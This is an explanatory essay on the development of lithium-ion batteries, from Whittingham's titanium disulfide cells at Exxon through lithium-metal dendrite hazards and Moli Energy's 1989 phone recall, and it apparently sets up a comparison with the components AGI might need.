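# Lithium-ion batteries from Whittingham's 1970s cells to Sony's 1991 product, and whether AGI needs a similar chain of components

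## How does a lithium-ion battery work, and which parts did it need?

A lithium-ion battery is a rechargeable battery in which lithium ions (lithium atoms that have lost one electron) move back and forth between two solid host materials. Most phones, laptops and electric cars run on one. Stanley Whittingham, a British chemist at the oil company Exxon, had working rechargeable lithium cells by December 1972, according to Battery Technology's *Fifty Years Later*, but the first commercially successful lithium-ion battery was Sony's, in 1991. To explain the nineteen-year gap, we need to know what Sony's battery contained that Whittingham's cells lacked. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, may also depend on parts that someone has to discover separately.

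### Inside the cell

A battery cell has two electrodes, the solid bodies where its chemical reactions take place. The anode is the negative electrode, which gives up electrons when the battery is in use, and the cathode is the positive electrode, which takes them up. Strict electrochemical usage swaps the names while the cell charges, but battery makers keep the same names throughout. The electrolyte between the electrodes, a lithium salt in an organic liquid, carries ions but not electrons. If electrons could cross inside the cell, the battery would drain without powering the device. A separator, a thin porous sheet of plastic soaked in electrolyte, keeps the electrodes from touching and short-circuiting.

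Take one lithium atom in a fully charged cell. It sits between sheets of carbon in the anode. When someone switches the phone on, the atom comes apart into an ion and an electron. The electron leaves through a metal foil, passes through the phone's circuits, where it does the useful work, and arrives at the cathode, a layered crystal of cobalt oxide. The ion takes the inside route, through the electrolyte and the pores of the separator, and slips in between the layers of the same crystal. There the electron settles on a cobalt atom and lowers its charge from +4 to +3, while the ion's positive charge keeps the crystal neutral overall. During charging, the charger pulls the electron off the cobalt and drives it round to the carbon, and the ion goes back through the liquid to meet it. In symbols, with discharge running from left to right:

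LiC₆ + CoO₂ ⇌ C₆ + LiCoO₂

That equation is an idealisation. Manthiram (2020), in *A reflection on lithium-ion battery cathode chemistry*, explains that the cobalt oxide crystal starts to lose oxygen once more than about half of its lithium has left, so practical cells leave the other half in place. The equation correctly shows that both solids keep their structure. In *Brief History and Future of the Lithium-Ion Battery* (2019), Akira Yoshino, who built the first cells of this type at the Japanese chemical company Asahi Kasei, attributes the cell's long service life to this absence of chemical transformation. He also points out that a completely discharged cell holds all its lithium in the cathode.

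### Voltage, capacity and energy density

Voltage is the energy delivered per unit of charge, and one volt is one joule per coulomb. Electrons have more energy in the anode than in the cathode, and this difference sets the cell's voltage. A designer can therefore raise the voltage by choosing an anode in which electrons have more energy or a cathode in which they have less. Capacity is the amount of charge the cell can deliver, measured in ampere-hours (Ah), where 1 Ah is a current of one ampere for one hour. The stored energy is the voltage times the capacity, so a cell that delivers 1 Ah at 3.6 V stores 3.6 watt-hours (Wh), three times as much as a cell that delivers 1 Ah at 1.2 V. Energy density is the stored energy per kilogram (Wh/kg) or per litre (Wh/L).

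The theoretical capacity of an anode follows from counting atoms, since each lithium atom supplies one electron. Faraday's constant, the charge on one mole of electrons, is 96,485 coulombs, and dividing by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives 26.8 Ah per mole. A mole of lithium weighs 6.94 g:

26.8 Ah ÷ 6.94 g = 3.86 Ah/g, or about 3,860 mAh/g

Graphite, the ordered form of carbon, can hold at most one lithium for every six carbon atoms. Six moles of carbon weigh 72.1 g:

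26.8 Ah ÷ 72.1 g = 0.372 Ah/g, or about 372 mAh/g

A graphite anode stores roughly a tenth as much charge per gram as metallic lithium. Whittingham (2019), in *The Origins of the Lithium Battery*, still considers this a major weakness of the modern cell, in which the carbon takes up half the volume.

For the whole cell, though, the loss is much smaller. Manthiram puts the practical capacity of lithium cobalt oxide at about 140 mAh/g, so each gram of graphite needs some 2.7 g of cathode to match it. Together they store about 102 mAh per gram. Replacing the graphite with lithium metal would raise this only to about 135, because the cathode makes up most of the weight either way. Using graphite therefore gives up nine tenths of the anode's capacity but only about a quarter of the combined capacity. That is an acceptable loss for a safer anode, provided that the cathode supplies a high voltage.

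At 3.6 V, the graphite and cobalt oxide pair can theoretically store about 366 Wh/kg. Real cells store far less because the foils, electrolyte, separator and can add weight. The first commercial cell, which used a less ordered carbon than graphite, stored about 80 Wh/kg and 200 Wh/L, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2019* (2019). *A non-academic perspective on the future of lithium-based batteries* gives 120 Wh/kg for 1991. But *History of the lithium-ion battery* gives that figure for Sony's second generation, which used a different carbon, so 80 Wh/kg seems the better figure for the original product.

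### Why lithium, and why not water

Lithium helps with both factors in the multiplication. It is the lightest metal, at 0.53 g per cubic centimetre, about half the density of water. Its standard potential is about −3.05 V against the standard hydrogen electrode, which chemists set at zero volts. A metal with a more negative potential gives up electrons more readily and produces a higher voltage against a given cathode.

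The same property rules out the usual water-based electrolyte. Lithium reacts with water on contact, and water would limit the voltage even without that reaction. Electrolysis can begin to split water into hydrogen and oxygen at 1.23 V, and Yoshino puts the limit for water-based batteries at around 1.5 V. The lead-acid cell exceeds this limit, at about 2 V, only because water splits very slowly on lead. Organic electrolytes can withstand 4 V or more.

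A lithium cell had to beat two established rechargeable batteries, lead-acid and nickel-cadmium. The French physicist Gaston Planté demonstrated the lead-acid battery in 1859–1860, and six such cells in series still make up the ordinary 12 V car battery. The Swedish inventor Waldemar Jungner described nickel-cadmium in 1899, and it later powered portable devices. Battery Technology compares the 2.4 V of Whittingham's cell with 1.3 V for the best batteries of 1972, but that figure fits nickel-cadmium and not lead-acid, which gives about 2 V per cell. The Faraday calculation is a fairer test, and it gives about 170 Wh/kg for lead-acid and about 200 for nickel-cadmium, counting only the substances that react. Lithium-ion's 366 is around twice the theoretical maximum of either rival.

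Disposable lithium batteries first went on sale in the late 1960s, according to *Brief History of Early Lithium-Battery Development* (Reddy, Mauger and colleagues, 2020). Lithium cells have powered pacemakers since 1972, and Sanyo began selling a lithium–manganese oxide battery in 1975. These products show that manufacturers could already handle lithium metal, keep water out and seal the result in a can. Recharging was harder because lithium that returns to a metal anode tends to pile up as dendrites, which are needle-like or mossy growths that can reach across the cell and short-circuit it.

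### Intercalation

A rechargeable electrode must return to its original state hundreds of times. In a lead-acid cell, both electrodes turn into lead sulfate on discharge, and every charge has to rebuild the original solids. Intercalation avoids this rebuilding because ions move in and out of gaps in a solid without breaking its structure.

Titanium disulfide, the cathode in Whittingham's cell, is the standard example of intercalation. The crystal is a stack of sheets, each with a layer of titanium atoms between two layers of sulfur. Strong bonds hold each sheet together, but only weak forces hold the sheets to each other, and lithium ions fit between them. Whittingham reports that the crystal expands by less than 10% as lithium enters and returns to its initial state when the lithium leaves.

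Few solids make good hosts. Reddy and colleagues write that a host must be crystalline, have empty sites for the ions, and conduct both ions and electrons. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences lists further requirements for an ideal battery host: it should supply a large and constant energy per ion however full it is, not dissolve in the electrolyte, keep out the electrolyte's own molecules, and work close to room temperature. A material can do well on most of these and fail on one. Graphite takes up lithium readily, but in the early electrolytes it also let in solvent molecules, which split its sheets apart. Cobalt oxide gives a far higher voltage than titanium disulfide but does not conduct electrons well at every lithium content, so cell makers have to mix in carbon black, a fine conducting soot.

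### What chemists already had in 1972

Intercalation was old by then. Manthiram traces it to 1841, when a chemist first got sulfate ions into graphite. In 1938 the German chemist Walter Rüdorff built a cell that shuttled hydrogen sulfate ions between two graphite electrodes. It contained no lithium, but it had the layout of the modern battery, with ions passing between two host materials. In 1965 Rüdorff also put lithium into titanium disulfide, though he did it chemically, with lithium dissolved in liquid ammonia, rather than in a battery.

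The solvents came from a doctoral thesis at Berkeley. In *Electrochemical Studies in Cyclic Esters*, Harris (1958) measured how well common salts dissolved and conducted in four organic liquids, including ethylene carbonate and propylene carbonate. He then passed current through the solutions to see which metals would plate out. Lithium bromide in propylene carbonate gave metallic lithium with only slight bubbling. Sodium and potassium also plated out, but magnesium and aluminium did not. The lithium result mattered most for batteries because it showed that the liquid could withstand a voltage at which lithium metal forms. Harris presented the work as general electrochemistry and metal plating. Propylene carbonate went into Sony's first cells. Ethylene carbonate turned out to be the solvent that graphite needed, but battery makers generally passed it over until around 1990, three decades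 after the thesis, because it is solid at room temperature.

Research on solids was the third line of earlier work that the lithium-ion battery built on. In 1967 Y. Yao and J. T. Kummer reported on beta-alumina, an aluminium oxide with sodium ions between its layers. According to *Ionic Motion in Solid Electrolytes*, those ions conduct about as well at room temperature as sodium ions do in salt water. There had been little interest in solid electrolytes before the 1967 report. Ford proposed a battery that used beta-alumina as the electrolyte between molten sodium and molten sulfur and had to run at 300–350 °C.

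Whittingham came to intercalation batteries through this material. He wanted to measure how fast sodium moved through a crystal of it. Platinum contacts conduct electrons but block ions, so he needed an electrode that conducted both, and he found one in a tungsten oxide with sodium in the tunnels of its crystal structure. The electrodes of a rechargeable battery also need to admit ions and electrons together, over a wide range of compositions. Whittingham says this measurement problem played a key role in the development of lithium batteries.

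The table below compares the 1991 cell with what chemists had in 1972. It lists only components, meaning parts or methods the cell needs to work well enough for people to use. It leaves out demand for portable electronics, which also mattered. The safety row is based on Yoshino's judgement that earlier rechargeable lithium cells failed to reach the market because they were unsafe.

| Part or method | What it has to do | In the 1991 cell | Position in 1972 |
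|---|---|---|---|
| Cathode | Take up lithium reversibly at a high voltage, and bring the cell's lithium with it | Lithium cobalt oxide, about 4 V against lithium | Titanium disulfide, under 2.5 V and made without lithium |
| Anode | Hold lithium at close to the potential of the metal, without metal forming | Petroleum coke, a partly ordered carbon made from oil residue | Metallic lithium; chemists had made LiC₆ but had no working carbon electrode |
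| Electrolyte | Carry lithium ions but not electrons, and withstand about 4 V | Lithium hexafluorophosphate (a salt) in propylene carbonate | Solvent known since 1958 |
| Solid electrolyte interphase (SEI) | Form a thin film on the anode that passes lithium ions and stops the electrolyte decomposing | Stable enough on coke | No carbon and liquid electrolyte known to work together |
| Separator | Keep the electrodes apart and let ions through | Porous plastic film | Available; disposable lithium cells used polypropylene |
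| Conducting additive | Bring electrons to every grain of the cathode | Carbon black | Available; titanium disulfide did not need it |
| Safety in ordinary use | Survive repeated charging and rough handling without fire | No metallic lithium in either electrode | Unsolved for rechargeable lithium cells |
| Production methods | Make thin, uniform, water-free cells in large numbers | Sony's production line | None for rechargeable lithium-ion cells |

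## Why did Exxon's titanium disulfide battery never reach a large market?

Whittingham's battery came out of research on superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. In September 1972 he joined a new Exxon laboratory in Linden, New Jersey, in a group of six scientists under the physical chemist Fred Gamble. The group was studying tantalum disulfide, a layered superconductor. According to Batteries International's *Stanley Whittingham* (2016), they inserted various atoms and molecules between its layers to see how each one changed the temperature at which superconductivity began, and found that potassium worked best.

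The potassium compound was also surprisingly stable. Whittingham made it by dipping tantalum disulfide crystals into a solution of potassium hydroxide in water, and the compound survived in the water even though metallic potassium reacts violently with it. He inferred that potassium releases so much energy on entering the crystal that too little remains to drive the reaction with water. A battery could deliver the released energy as electric current. He measured a couple of volts, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They developed the world's most powerful battery* (2019), a popular account of the Nobel Prize work.

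Whittingham replaced potassium with lithium because potassium was too dangerous, and tantalum with titanium because tantalum was too heavy. A mole of either disulfide can take up one mole of lithium, but a mole of tantalum disulfide weighs 245 g and a mole of titanium disulfide only 112 g. Faraday's law therefore gives theoretical capacities of 109 mAh/g for tantalum disulfide and 239 mAh/g for titanium disulfide.

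### Why an oil company wanted a battery

Exxon had set up the laboratory to prepare for the end of oil. According to Battery Technology, scientists then expected the world's supplies to be in serious decline by 2000 and to run out in about fifty years. In InsideClimate News' *Nobel Prize in Chemistry Honors 3 Who Enabled a 'Fossil Fuel-Free World'* (2019), Whittingham recalls that he could work on anything related to energy, as long as it wasn't petroleum or chemicals. He told Batteries International that Exxon invested in research the way it invested in drilling, where it expected one well in five to pay off.

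In January 1973, Whittingham spent five or ten minutes explaining the battery to a subcommittee of Exxon's board, and within a week the company agreed to invest. In *From petroleum to power sources*, the historian Matthew Eisler (2024) describes the research as a hedge, because Exxon worried after the 1973 oil embargo that carmakers might build electric vehicles. That motive is plausible, but the embargo can only have made existing work more urgent. The embargo began in October 1973, and Exxon had already filed its first American patent application for the battery on 10 September.

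### The cell and its first tests

Whittingham considers titanium disulfide an almost ideal cathode. It conducts electrons like a metal, so the electrode needs no carbon black, and lithium moves through it quickly. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2019), the technical background to the prize, gives an estimated diffusion coefficient of 10⁻⁷ cm²/s. Diffusion time is roughly the distance squared divided by this coefficient, so an ion would take about ten seconds to cross a grain 10 micrometres wide.

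Titanium disulfide and lithium also form a single solid solution. As lithium enters, the composition changes smoothly from TiS₂ to LiTiS₂, and the crystal never splits into lithium-rich and lithium-poor regions with different structures. The cell therefore spends no energy on building new phases. During discharge the reactions are:

Anode: Li → Li⁺ + e⁻

Cathode: TiS₂ + Li⁺ + e⁻ → LiTiS₂

Whole cell: x Li + TiS₂ ⇌ LiₓTiS₂, with x between 0 and 1

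The voltage gradually falls as x increases, because each new electron occupies a slightly higher energy level in the crystal. At the 2.1 V that Reddy and colleagues list for this pair, the full reaction yields about 470 Wh per kilogram of reactants. That is more than twice the theoretical figure for lead-acid or nickel-cadmium, and it also exceeds the 366 Wh/kg of graphite and cobalt oxide, because lithium metal weighs so little. But the metal dissolves during discharge and has to form again during charging, which was much harder to repeat than the cathode reaction.

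Whittingham published his work on the battery in 1976, and its two best-known results come from different cells. One cell used an electrolyte of lithium hexafluorophosphate in propylene carbonate and gave 2.5 V and an initial current of 10 mA per square centimetre of electrode.

The other cell, described in Whittingham's patent *Chalcogenide battery* (1977), provided the endurance record. He pressed a mixture of 90% titanium disulfide powder and 10% Teflon binder into a steel mesh with an area of 2 cm² on each face. The electrolyte was lithium perchlorate (LiClO₄) in a mixture of two ethers. The fresh cell gave 2.8 V. He cycled it at 1 mA/cm², a tenth of the first cell's current density, and each cycle used only 4% of the theoretical capacity. After more than 1,100 cycles, a full discharge still delivered over 70% of the theoretical capacity.

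The 1,100 cycles were good evidence that the cathode reaction could be reversed many times, but weaker evidence for a practical battery. Each cycle used only 4% of the cell's capacity, so together they moved only as much charge as 44 full discharges. For a harder test with a different electrolyte, Whittingham reports 16 cycles at 10 or 20 mA, using an average of 58% of the cell's capacity per cycle.

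The patent also covers a way of building the cell in its discharged state, with the lithium already in the cathode. This made the cell easier to manufacture, because LiTiS₂ tolerates ordinary air fairly well, whereas a sheet of lithium would normally require assembly in argon. Manufacturers now build almost all lithium-ion cells discharged. In Whittingham's cell, though, the first charge deposited metallic lithium on the anode, so the same hazard remained in use. He listed the possible anode metals by their groups in the periodic table and expressly excluded carbon.

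### From car batteries to watch batteries

Exxon Enterprises, the company's new-venture arm, took over the work of scaling up the battery. It built cells of up to 45 Wh, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. Batteries International gives the figure as 45 Ah, which would be about twice as much energy. Exxon exhibited cells measuring 6 by 4 by 1 inches at an electric vehicle show in Chicago in 1977. An electric car with a 20 kWh battery would have needed more than 400 cells of 45 Wh.

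The products that followed were far smaller. In *The Exxon Rechargeable Cells* (1980), a talk on behalf of Exxon's Battery Division, Malachesky describes two button cells as "very limited performance" products. The LTS-90 held 90 mAh and served mainly as a sample of the technology. The LTS-25, designed for solar-powered watches, held 25 mAh, or roughly 0.04 Wh, about a thousandth of the energy in the largest cells. A quartz watch with hands uses about 20 mAh a year, so the cell could run one for a year even in the dark.

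Both had an anode of lithium-aluminium alloy, which was safer than pure lithium but crumbled when the cell discharged deeply. After seven deep discharges, the watch cell had lost about half of its initial 23 mAh. When each cycle used only 5% of its capacity, it could still deliver 15 to 19 mAh after about 211 cycles, and Malachesky estimated that it would last more than ten years in a watch. He ruled out watches with liquid crystal displays because they usually needed a backlight, which drew more current than the cells could comfortably supply.

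Malachesky also tested the larger button cell with a pure lithium anode and a newer electrolyte. It held 40 to 50 mAh more than the alloy version, but its capacity began to drop after 20 to 25 cycles. Some of the lost capacity came back at lower currents. These figures are the best evidence of Exxon's progress by the end of the 1970s. In a device that needed a full recharge every day, the alloy version would have lost half its capacity in a week, and the pure lithium version would have started to lose capacity within a month.

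The Swiss company Ebauches put a titanium disulfide button cell in a solar wristwatch. Battery Technology reports that the chemistry had no other use except in a few demonstration pieces, such as a solar clock that Whittingham built in 1977.

Exxon supplied alloy button cells in small numbers, but its large cells never got past the prototype stage, so whether the battery was commercialised depends on which cells we mean. Batteries International credits Whittingham's discovery with leading to the first commercial rechargeable lithium batteries, and Reddy and colleagues include Exxon in a table of commercial systems under 1978. But Monroe (2020), in *Building a better battery*, writes that the battery failed commercially, and Eisler judges it too volatile for commercial use. The table in Reddy and colleagues also lists 280 Wh/L for the chemistry. Malachesky's figure of 1.8 Ah per cubic inch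 works out at only about 190 Wh/L, so the higher number probably describes a different cell.

Pereira, Amatucci and colleagues (2015), in *Lithium–titanium disulfide rechargeable cell performance after 35 years of storage*, tested four of the button cells and found that they had kept more than half their capacity. Whittingham, a co-author, described the cells as very expensive and extremely well sealed, according to Inside Science's *How Some Nobel Prize-Winning Battery Research Weathered the Test of Time*. Nobody had used the four cells before, so the test measured shelf life and not how many deep discharges they could survive.

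### Did fires end the project?

The most vivid explanation for Exxon's withdrawal is that the batteries kept catching fire. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular account, which names no witness, the fire brigade put out several fires and finally threatened to charge the laboratory for the special chemicals used on burning lithium. Scientific American's *40 Years Later* also mentions a tendency to burst into flames. In an interview for Eisler's earlier article, *Materials Research, Super Batteries, and the Technopolitics of Electric Automobility*, the physicist John Goodenough, who later led the work on cobalt oxide cathodes at Oxford, recalled that repeated charging turned the cell into an incendiary. But Goodenough never worked at Exxon, so his account is not first-hand.

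The people who did work at Exxon describe the danger in milder terms. Malachesky says the alloy anode was chosen because pure lithium reacted with the electrolyte and because the alloy brought the voltage closer to the 1.5 V that watchmakers wanted. He does not mention fires, but this is only weak evidence that there were none, since he ended his talk by offering the technology for licence and had a motive to leave them out. Whittingham writes that cells with pure lithium tend to be unstable, because the metal grows dendrites or breaks up into fine particles, and that Exxon used the alloy in its commercial cells because it was safer.

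The electrolyte was a hazard too. Exxon's large cells at first contained lithium perchlorate in a solvent called dioxolane. Perchlorates are strong oxidisers, so mixing them with a flammable liquid is risky. Rao, Francis and colleagues (1980) studied this combination in *Hazard Investigations of LiClO4 / Dioxolane Electrolyte*. Exxon replaced the perchlorate with a borate salt, but lithium plated less well from the new electrolyte, which made the lithium anode harder to recharge.

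These first-hand sources support the claim that Exxon's chemists considered both the lithium and the electrolyte dangerous and changed them. They do not establish how many fires there were, or that a fire led Exxon to stop the project. Even in the Academy's version, Exxon responded to the fires by altering the cell, and the project continued for several years.

Eisler offers a deeper reason why development got so far with the hazard unresolved. He argues that Whittingham concentrated on the cathode and paired it with metallic lithium as an interim test anode, and that materials researchers generally chose compounds for their energy and power and left others to turn them into safe batteries. This describes the early work well, since the discovery was a cathode material, but it describes Exxon as a whole less well. By the late 1970s the company had a division working on seals, separators and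 storage life, and it had accepted a lower voltage and a smaller capacity to use the alloy.

### Was titanium disulfide too expensive?

Another common explanation is the cathode. Titanium disulfide can react with moisture to give off hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas, and it was not easy to make well. Exxon Research and Engineering's *Rechargeable electrochemical cell with cathode of stoichiometric titanium disulfide* describes heating powdered titanium to between 475 and 600 °C in sulfur vapour at a carefully controlled pressure. Whittingham mentions a more commercially viable route from titanium tetrachloride and hydrogen sulfide. He also says that researchers in the late 1970s were looking for replacements with higher energy density, lower cost or both.

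Cost would have mattered much more in a car than in a watch. At 239 mAh/g, the LTS-25 needed only about a tenth of a gram of titanium disulfide. A 20 kWh car battery would have needed about 40 kg, even if every gram delivered its full capacity. An expensive cathode could have hurt Exxon's original plan, but it can hardly explain why the button cells sold so little. Moisture seems an even smaller problem, because any factory handling lithium metal already had to keep water out.

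### Cheap oil and a small market

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences attributes the end of the project to the price of oil, which fell sharply in the early 1980s and forced Exxon to make cutbacks. Scientific American likewise reports that companies and governments shut down their battery research once oil was cheap again. Cheaper oil can explain why Exxon stopped paying for a car battery, but not why it had no car battery to sell by then, or why Malachesky was offering the watch-cell technology to outsiders before the price fell.

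Exxon's own vehicle programme suggests that its large lithium cell was not ready, whatever happened to the oil price. According to Green Car Reports, Exxon's engineers first looked at all-electric cars but considered the batteries of the time inadequate. They turned to a hybrid that combined a petrol engine with lead-acid batteries, and installed it in a Chrysler Cordoba in 1978, a year after Exxon had shown its large lithium cells in Chicago. In 1981 Exxon delivered a hybrid Toyota Cressida to Japan, InsideClimate News reports. Exxon's engineers therefore preferred lead-acid to the company's own invention while Exxon was still interested in electric drive and before oil became cheap.

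Whittingham says that the invention came too early and that the market for batteries "just wasn't going to be big enough." An inventor has reason to prefer this explanation to one that blames his battery's performance, but Whittingham seems to be right about the cells Exxon could make. Solar watches used tiny batteries, and Battery Technology reports that Exxon considered the application insignificant.

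But the market was small partly because of the anode. A battery that could survive hundreds of deep discharges would have had many more uses than one that suited only an analog watch. I therefore think the anode mostly explains why Exxon had no large product, and the oil price mostly explains why it stopped trying to develop one.

Exxon licensed the technology to three companies, one each in Asia, Europe and the United States. Whittingham remembers little discussion before Exxon stopped its work: "One day they just said, 'We're going to stop doing this.'" Other researchers kept working with his cathode. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which was developing rechargeable cells for NASA's space missions, compared cathode materials for several years and chose titanium disulfide for its reversibility, according to *Advances in Li-TiS2 cell technology*. The laboratory's engineers then spent two years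 trying to make the cells last for more cycles.

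## Why could batteries with lithium metal not be made safe?

A rechargeable lithium metal battery has to rebuild its anode at every charge by depositing lithium from the electrolyte, a process called plating. The new layer tends to be rougher than the one it replaces.

Lithium has little room to plate unevenly. By Faraday's law, each milliampere-hour of charge per square centimetre plates a layer of lithium about 5 micrometres thick. A cell that stores 3 mAh/cm² therefore plates about 15 micrometres at every full charge, and a typical separator is about 25 micrometres thick. An even layer does no harm because it fills the space that the dissolved metal left. If the same lithium grew on only a tenth of the surface, it would stand 150 micrometres tall, six times the thickness of the separator.

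### How dendrites grow

One cause of uneven plating is a shortage of ions. Charging removes lithium ions from the liquid next to the anode, and others have to diffuse in to replace them. In 1901 the chemist Henry Sand studied this shortage in a copper solution. At a high enough current, the concentration at the electrode drops to zero after a delay that electrochemists call Sand's time:

τ = πD × [cF ÷ 2J(1 − t₊)]²

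Here D is the diffusion coefficient of the salt, c its concentration, F Faraday's constant, J the current per unit area and t₊ the share of the current that the lithium ions carry. Doubling the current cuts Sand's time to a quarter. With typical values for a battery electrolyte (D = 3 × 10⁻⁶ cm²/s, c = 1 mole per litre, t₊ = 0.4), it is about 17 hours at 1 mA/cm² and ten minutes at 10 mA/cm².

After that, any bump that reaches into liquid with more ions grows faster than the metal around it. *The pathway toward practical application of lithium-metal anodes for non-aqueous secondary batteries* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in glass capillaries in which lithium grew as moss before Sand's time and as needles after it. A special separator easily held back the moss, but the needles went through.

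The formula assumes a deep pool of liquid. In a real cell, the cathode releases new ions a fraction of a millimetre from the lithium, so the liquid may never run out of ions at ordinary charging currents. Dendrites still grow, and Li and colleagues tentatively attribute this to irregularities in the electrode or in the film on its surface.

Bare lithium reacts with the electrolyte on contact, forming a film called the solid electrolyte interphase (SEI). Lithium ions pass through the film and plate underneath it. Where they plate unevenly, the growing metal strains the film until it cracks. Lithium then grows out of the crack as the first dendrite, according to *Confronting the Challenges in Lithium Anodes for Lithium Metal Batteries*, and the unevenness increases with each cycle. In 2025, *Observation of Electroplating in a Lithium-Metal Battery Model Using Magnetic Resonance Microscopy*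 described the mechanisms of lithium deposition as only partly understood.

### Dead lithium

When the cell discharges, a whisker can dissolve first at its root, because the film there is newer and thinner than the film near the tip. The rest of the whisker, which battery researchers call dead lithium, then loses its electrical contact with the anode. It is still metallic lithium wrapped in its film, but it can no longer supply electrons to the circuit.

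If a cell has no spare lithium and loses 1% of it per cycle, only 37% is left after 100 cycles. A manufacturer can hide the loss by putting in more metal than the cathode needs. With four times the necessary lithium, the same cell could run for 300 cycles before its capacity fell. But the extra metal adds weight. The lost lithium also stays in the cell as a fine, reactive deposit, so a battery can become more dangerous while still performing well.

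Researchers understood much of this early. According to Li and colleagues, some had proposed by 1977 that dendrites react with the electrolyte until they lose contact. Exxon's scientists had also seen dendrites, and Garche (2016) illustrates the problem in *Li-Battery Safety* with an image credited to Russ Chianelli of Exxon.

### From a short circuit to a fire

A dendrite that crosses the separator and touches the cathode short-circuits the cell. A large current then runs through the thin metal dendrite and heats it rapidly.

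Garche estimates how hot a whole cell could get by dividing its stored energy by its heat capacity, about 1 kJ per kilogram per degree. A cell that stores 60 Wh/kg holds 216 kJ/kg, so a complete internal discharge would heat it by about 216 °C if no heat escaped. That would melt the lithium, at about 180 °C, and the separator. *Rapid Thermal Shutdown of Deep‐Eutectic‐Polymer Electrolyte Enabling Overheating Self‐Protection* gives melting points of 140 °C for polyethylene and 165 °C for polypropylene, the separator materials. Once the separator shrinks or melts, the electrodes can touch over a large area and the short circuit spreads.

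Chemical reactions add more heat as the SEI breaks down and the exposed lithium reacts with the electrolyte. Both reactions speed up as the temperature rises, and thermal runaway begins when the cell produces heat faster than it can lose it. The electrolyte is also fuel. According to Garche, a modern lithium-ion cell that stores 10 Wh of electrical energy contains another 30 Wh of chemical energy, mostly in the electrolyte.

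Dead lithium makes the early stage worse because its large surface reacts quickly wherever the film breaks. *Thermally Stable and Nonflammable Electrolytes for Lithium Metal Batteries* therefore predicts that runaway may start at a lower temperature than in a cell with a graphite anode. New cells contain no dead lithium, so safety tests on them do not measure this added risk.

### What the remedies cost

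Exxon responded by replacing the pure metal with a lithium-aluminium alloy. Whittingham explains that Exxon put sheets of aluminium and lithium into the cell, and the alloy formed when the electrolyte was added. During charging, lithium enters the aluminium instead of piling up on the surface. This happens at about 0.4 V above the potential of pure lithium, which leaves a margin before metallic lithium starts to plate.

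The margin lowers the cell's voltage by the same 0.4 V, out of little more than 2 V. The alloy also stores only about 790 mAh per gram, a fifth as much as pure lithium. The biggest drawback was short cycle life. Aluminium nearly doubles in volume as it forms the alloy and shrinks again when the lithium leaves, so repeated deep discharges break it into powder. Exxon's watch cell therefore tolerated only shallow discharges.

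Changing the electrolyte could improve the film or the supply of ions, though Exxon's switch to a safer salt had made plating worse. A more concentrated electrolyte lengthens Sand's time and a higher temperature makes the deposits more uniform, and Li and colleagues recommend combining the two. They also report that a current of 15 mA/cm² can smooth out existing dendrites, apparently because it heats them. However, a phone battery cannot run at 60 °C.

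A solid polymer electrolyte can work with lithium metal, but polymers conduct ions poorly at room temperature. The French company Bolloré built such batteries for electric cars and buses. One pack stored 2.8 kWh in 25 kg, according to Garche, and ran at 80 °C. These batteries are an exception to the general failure of rechargeable lithium metal, but a vehicle can keep its battery hot far more easily than a portable device can.

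Slow charging is the simplest remedy. A lower current gives ions more time to spread out and usually produces a denser deposit, though it does not remove the irregularities in the film. It also makes users wait longer, which was a serious drawback for portable electronics. People used a phone a little at a time over several days and then wanted it to recharge in a few hours, but the anode would have lasted longer if it had been discharged quickly and charged slowly.

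### Moli Energy and the NTT phone

The Canadian company Moli Energy took rechargeable lithium-metal batteries further into the consumer market than Exxon had. Rudi Haering, a physicist at the University of British Columbia, founded it in 1977 with backing from the mining company Teck. Its cathode was molybdenum disulfide, a layered material like Exxon's titanium disulfide, which the company could make from ore mined in British Columbia. Stiles, of Moli, wrote in *Performance and Safety Characteristics of Lithium-Molybdenum Disulfide Cells* that other researchers had examined the material and rejected it as impractical.

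Moli kept the pure lithium anode in its battery, the Molicel. *New lessons from the epic story of Moli Energy* (Jarratt, 2020) gives the Molicel's voltage as 2.2 V, while Reddy and colleagues list 1.8 V. Both can be right if the cell gave 2.2 V when nearly full and averaged 1.8 V over a discharge. Reddy and colleagues also give two figures for energy density, 60–65 Wh/kg in their text and 52 Wh/kg in a table. Even the higher figure is below the 80 Wh/kg of Sony's first cell. The cathode's low voltage cancelled the energy advantage that lithium metal was supposed to bring, and the lithium was still dangerous.

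Investors saw more promise in it. By 1984 Moli had more than 75 employees and planned two factories that would make 20 million cells a year. The company went public in 1986 and was spending a million dollars a month by 1988. Its factory in Maple Ridge, near Vancouver, made cells for phones and laptops in Japan. The first customer was the telephone company NTT, which put the cells in its TZ-802 mobile phone in 1988, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Sony' Camcorder Equipped with the 'Dream Battery'*.

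On 10 August 1989, one of the phones caught fire and caused minor burns to its user. A press release two days later attributed the fire to an internal short circuit in a cell damaged during manufacture. According to Jarratt, the final findings several months later were that lithium metal itself was the cause, because it was inherently unstable and unsuited to slow discharge followed by fast recharging.

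A factory can fix a manufacturing fault, so a company trying to save its product had reason to prefer the first finding. Both findings can be true, since a damaged cell would probably be the first to fail in a design with little safety margin. The later evidence favours the second. Li and colleagues write that intensive reliability tests by the Japanese companies NEC and Mitsui confirmed the fire risk, and that practical use of lithium metal batteries then ended.

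Ten thousand phones is a reasonable figure for the size of the recall, but it rests mainly on one Canadian account, Jarratt's. Asia Business Daily gives 10,000 batteries, though it is not an independent check because it lists Jarratt's article among its sources. *The story behind B.C.'s $1B battery setback* (Balakrishnan, 2024) confirms that NTT recalled every phone that ran on Molicels but gives no number.

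If it is right, one reported fire was enough to threaten Moli's whole plan. Suppose each phone held five cells, so that one cell in 50,000 had failed. At that rate, a year's production of 20 million cells would have led to 400 fires. The true rate could have been much lower or higher, since one fire is poor evidence for a rate, but Moli could not wait for more fires. For comparison, Garche puts the incident rate for lithium-ion cells in the low parts per million.

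The fire stopped Moli's sales, but the company already had high costs and a market that grew too slowly for its investors. In October 1989 the Toronto Stock Exchange suspended trading in its shares, and Moli laid off 56 of its 192 employees. The provincial government had lent it about $20 million, with the company's patents as security. According to Balakrishnan, the province demanded an interest payment of $430,000, which put Moli in default, and in February 1990 the company went into receivership.

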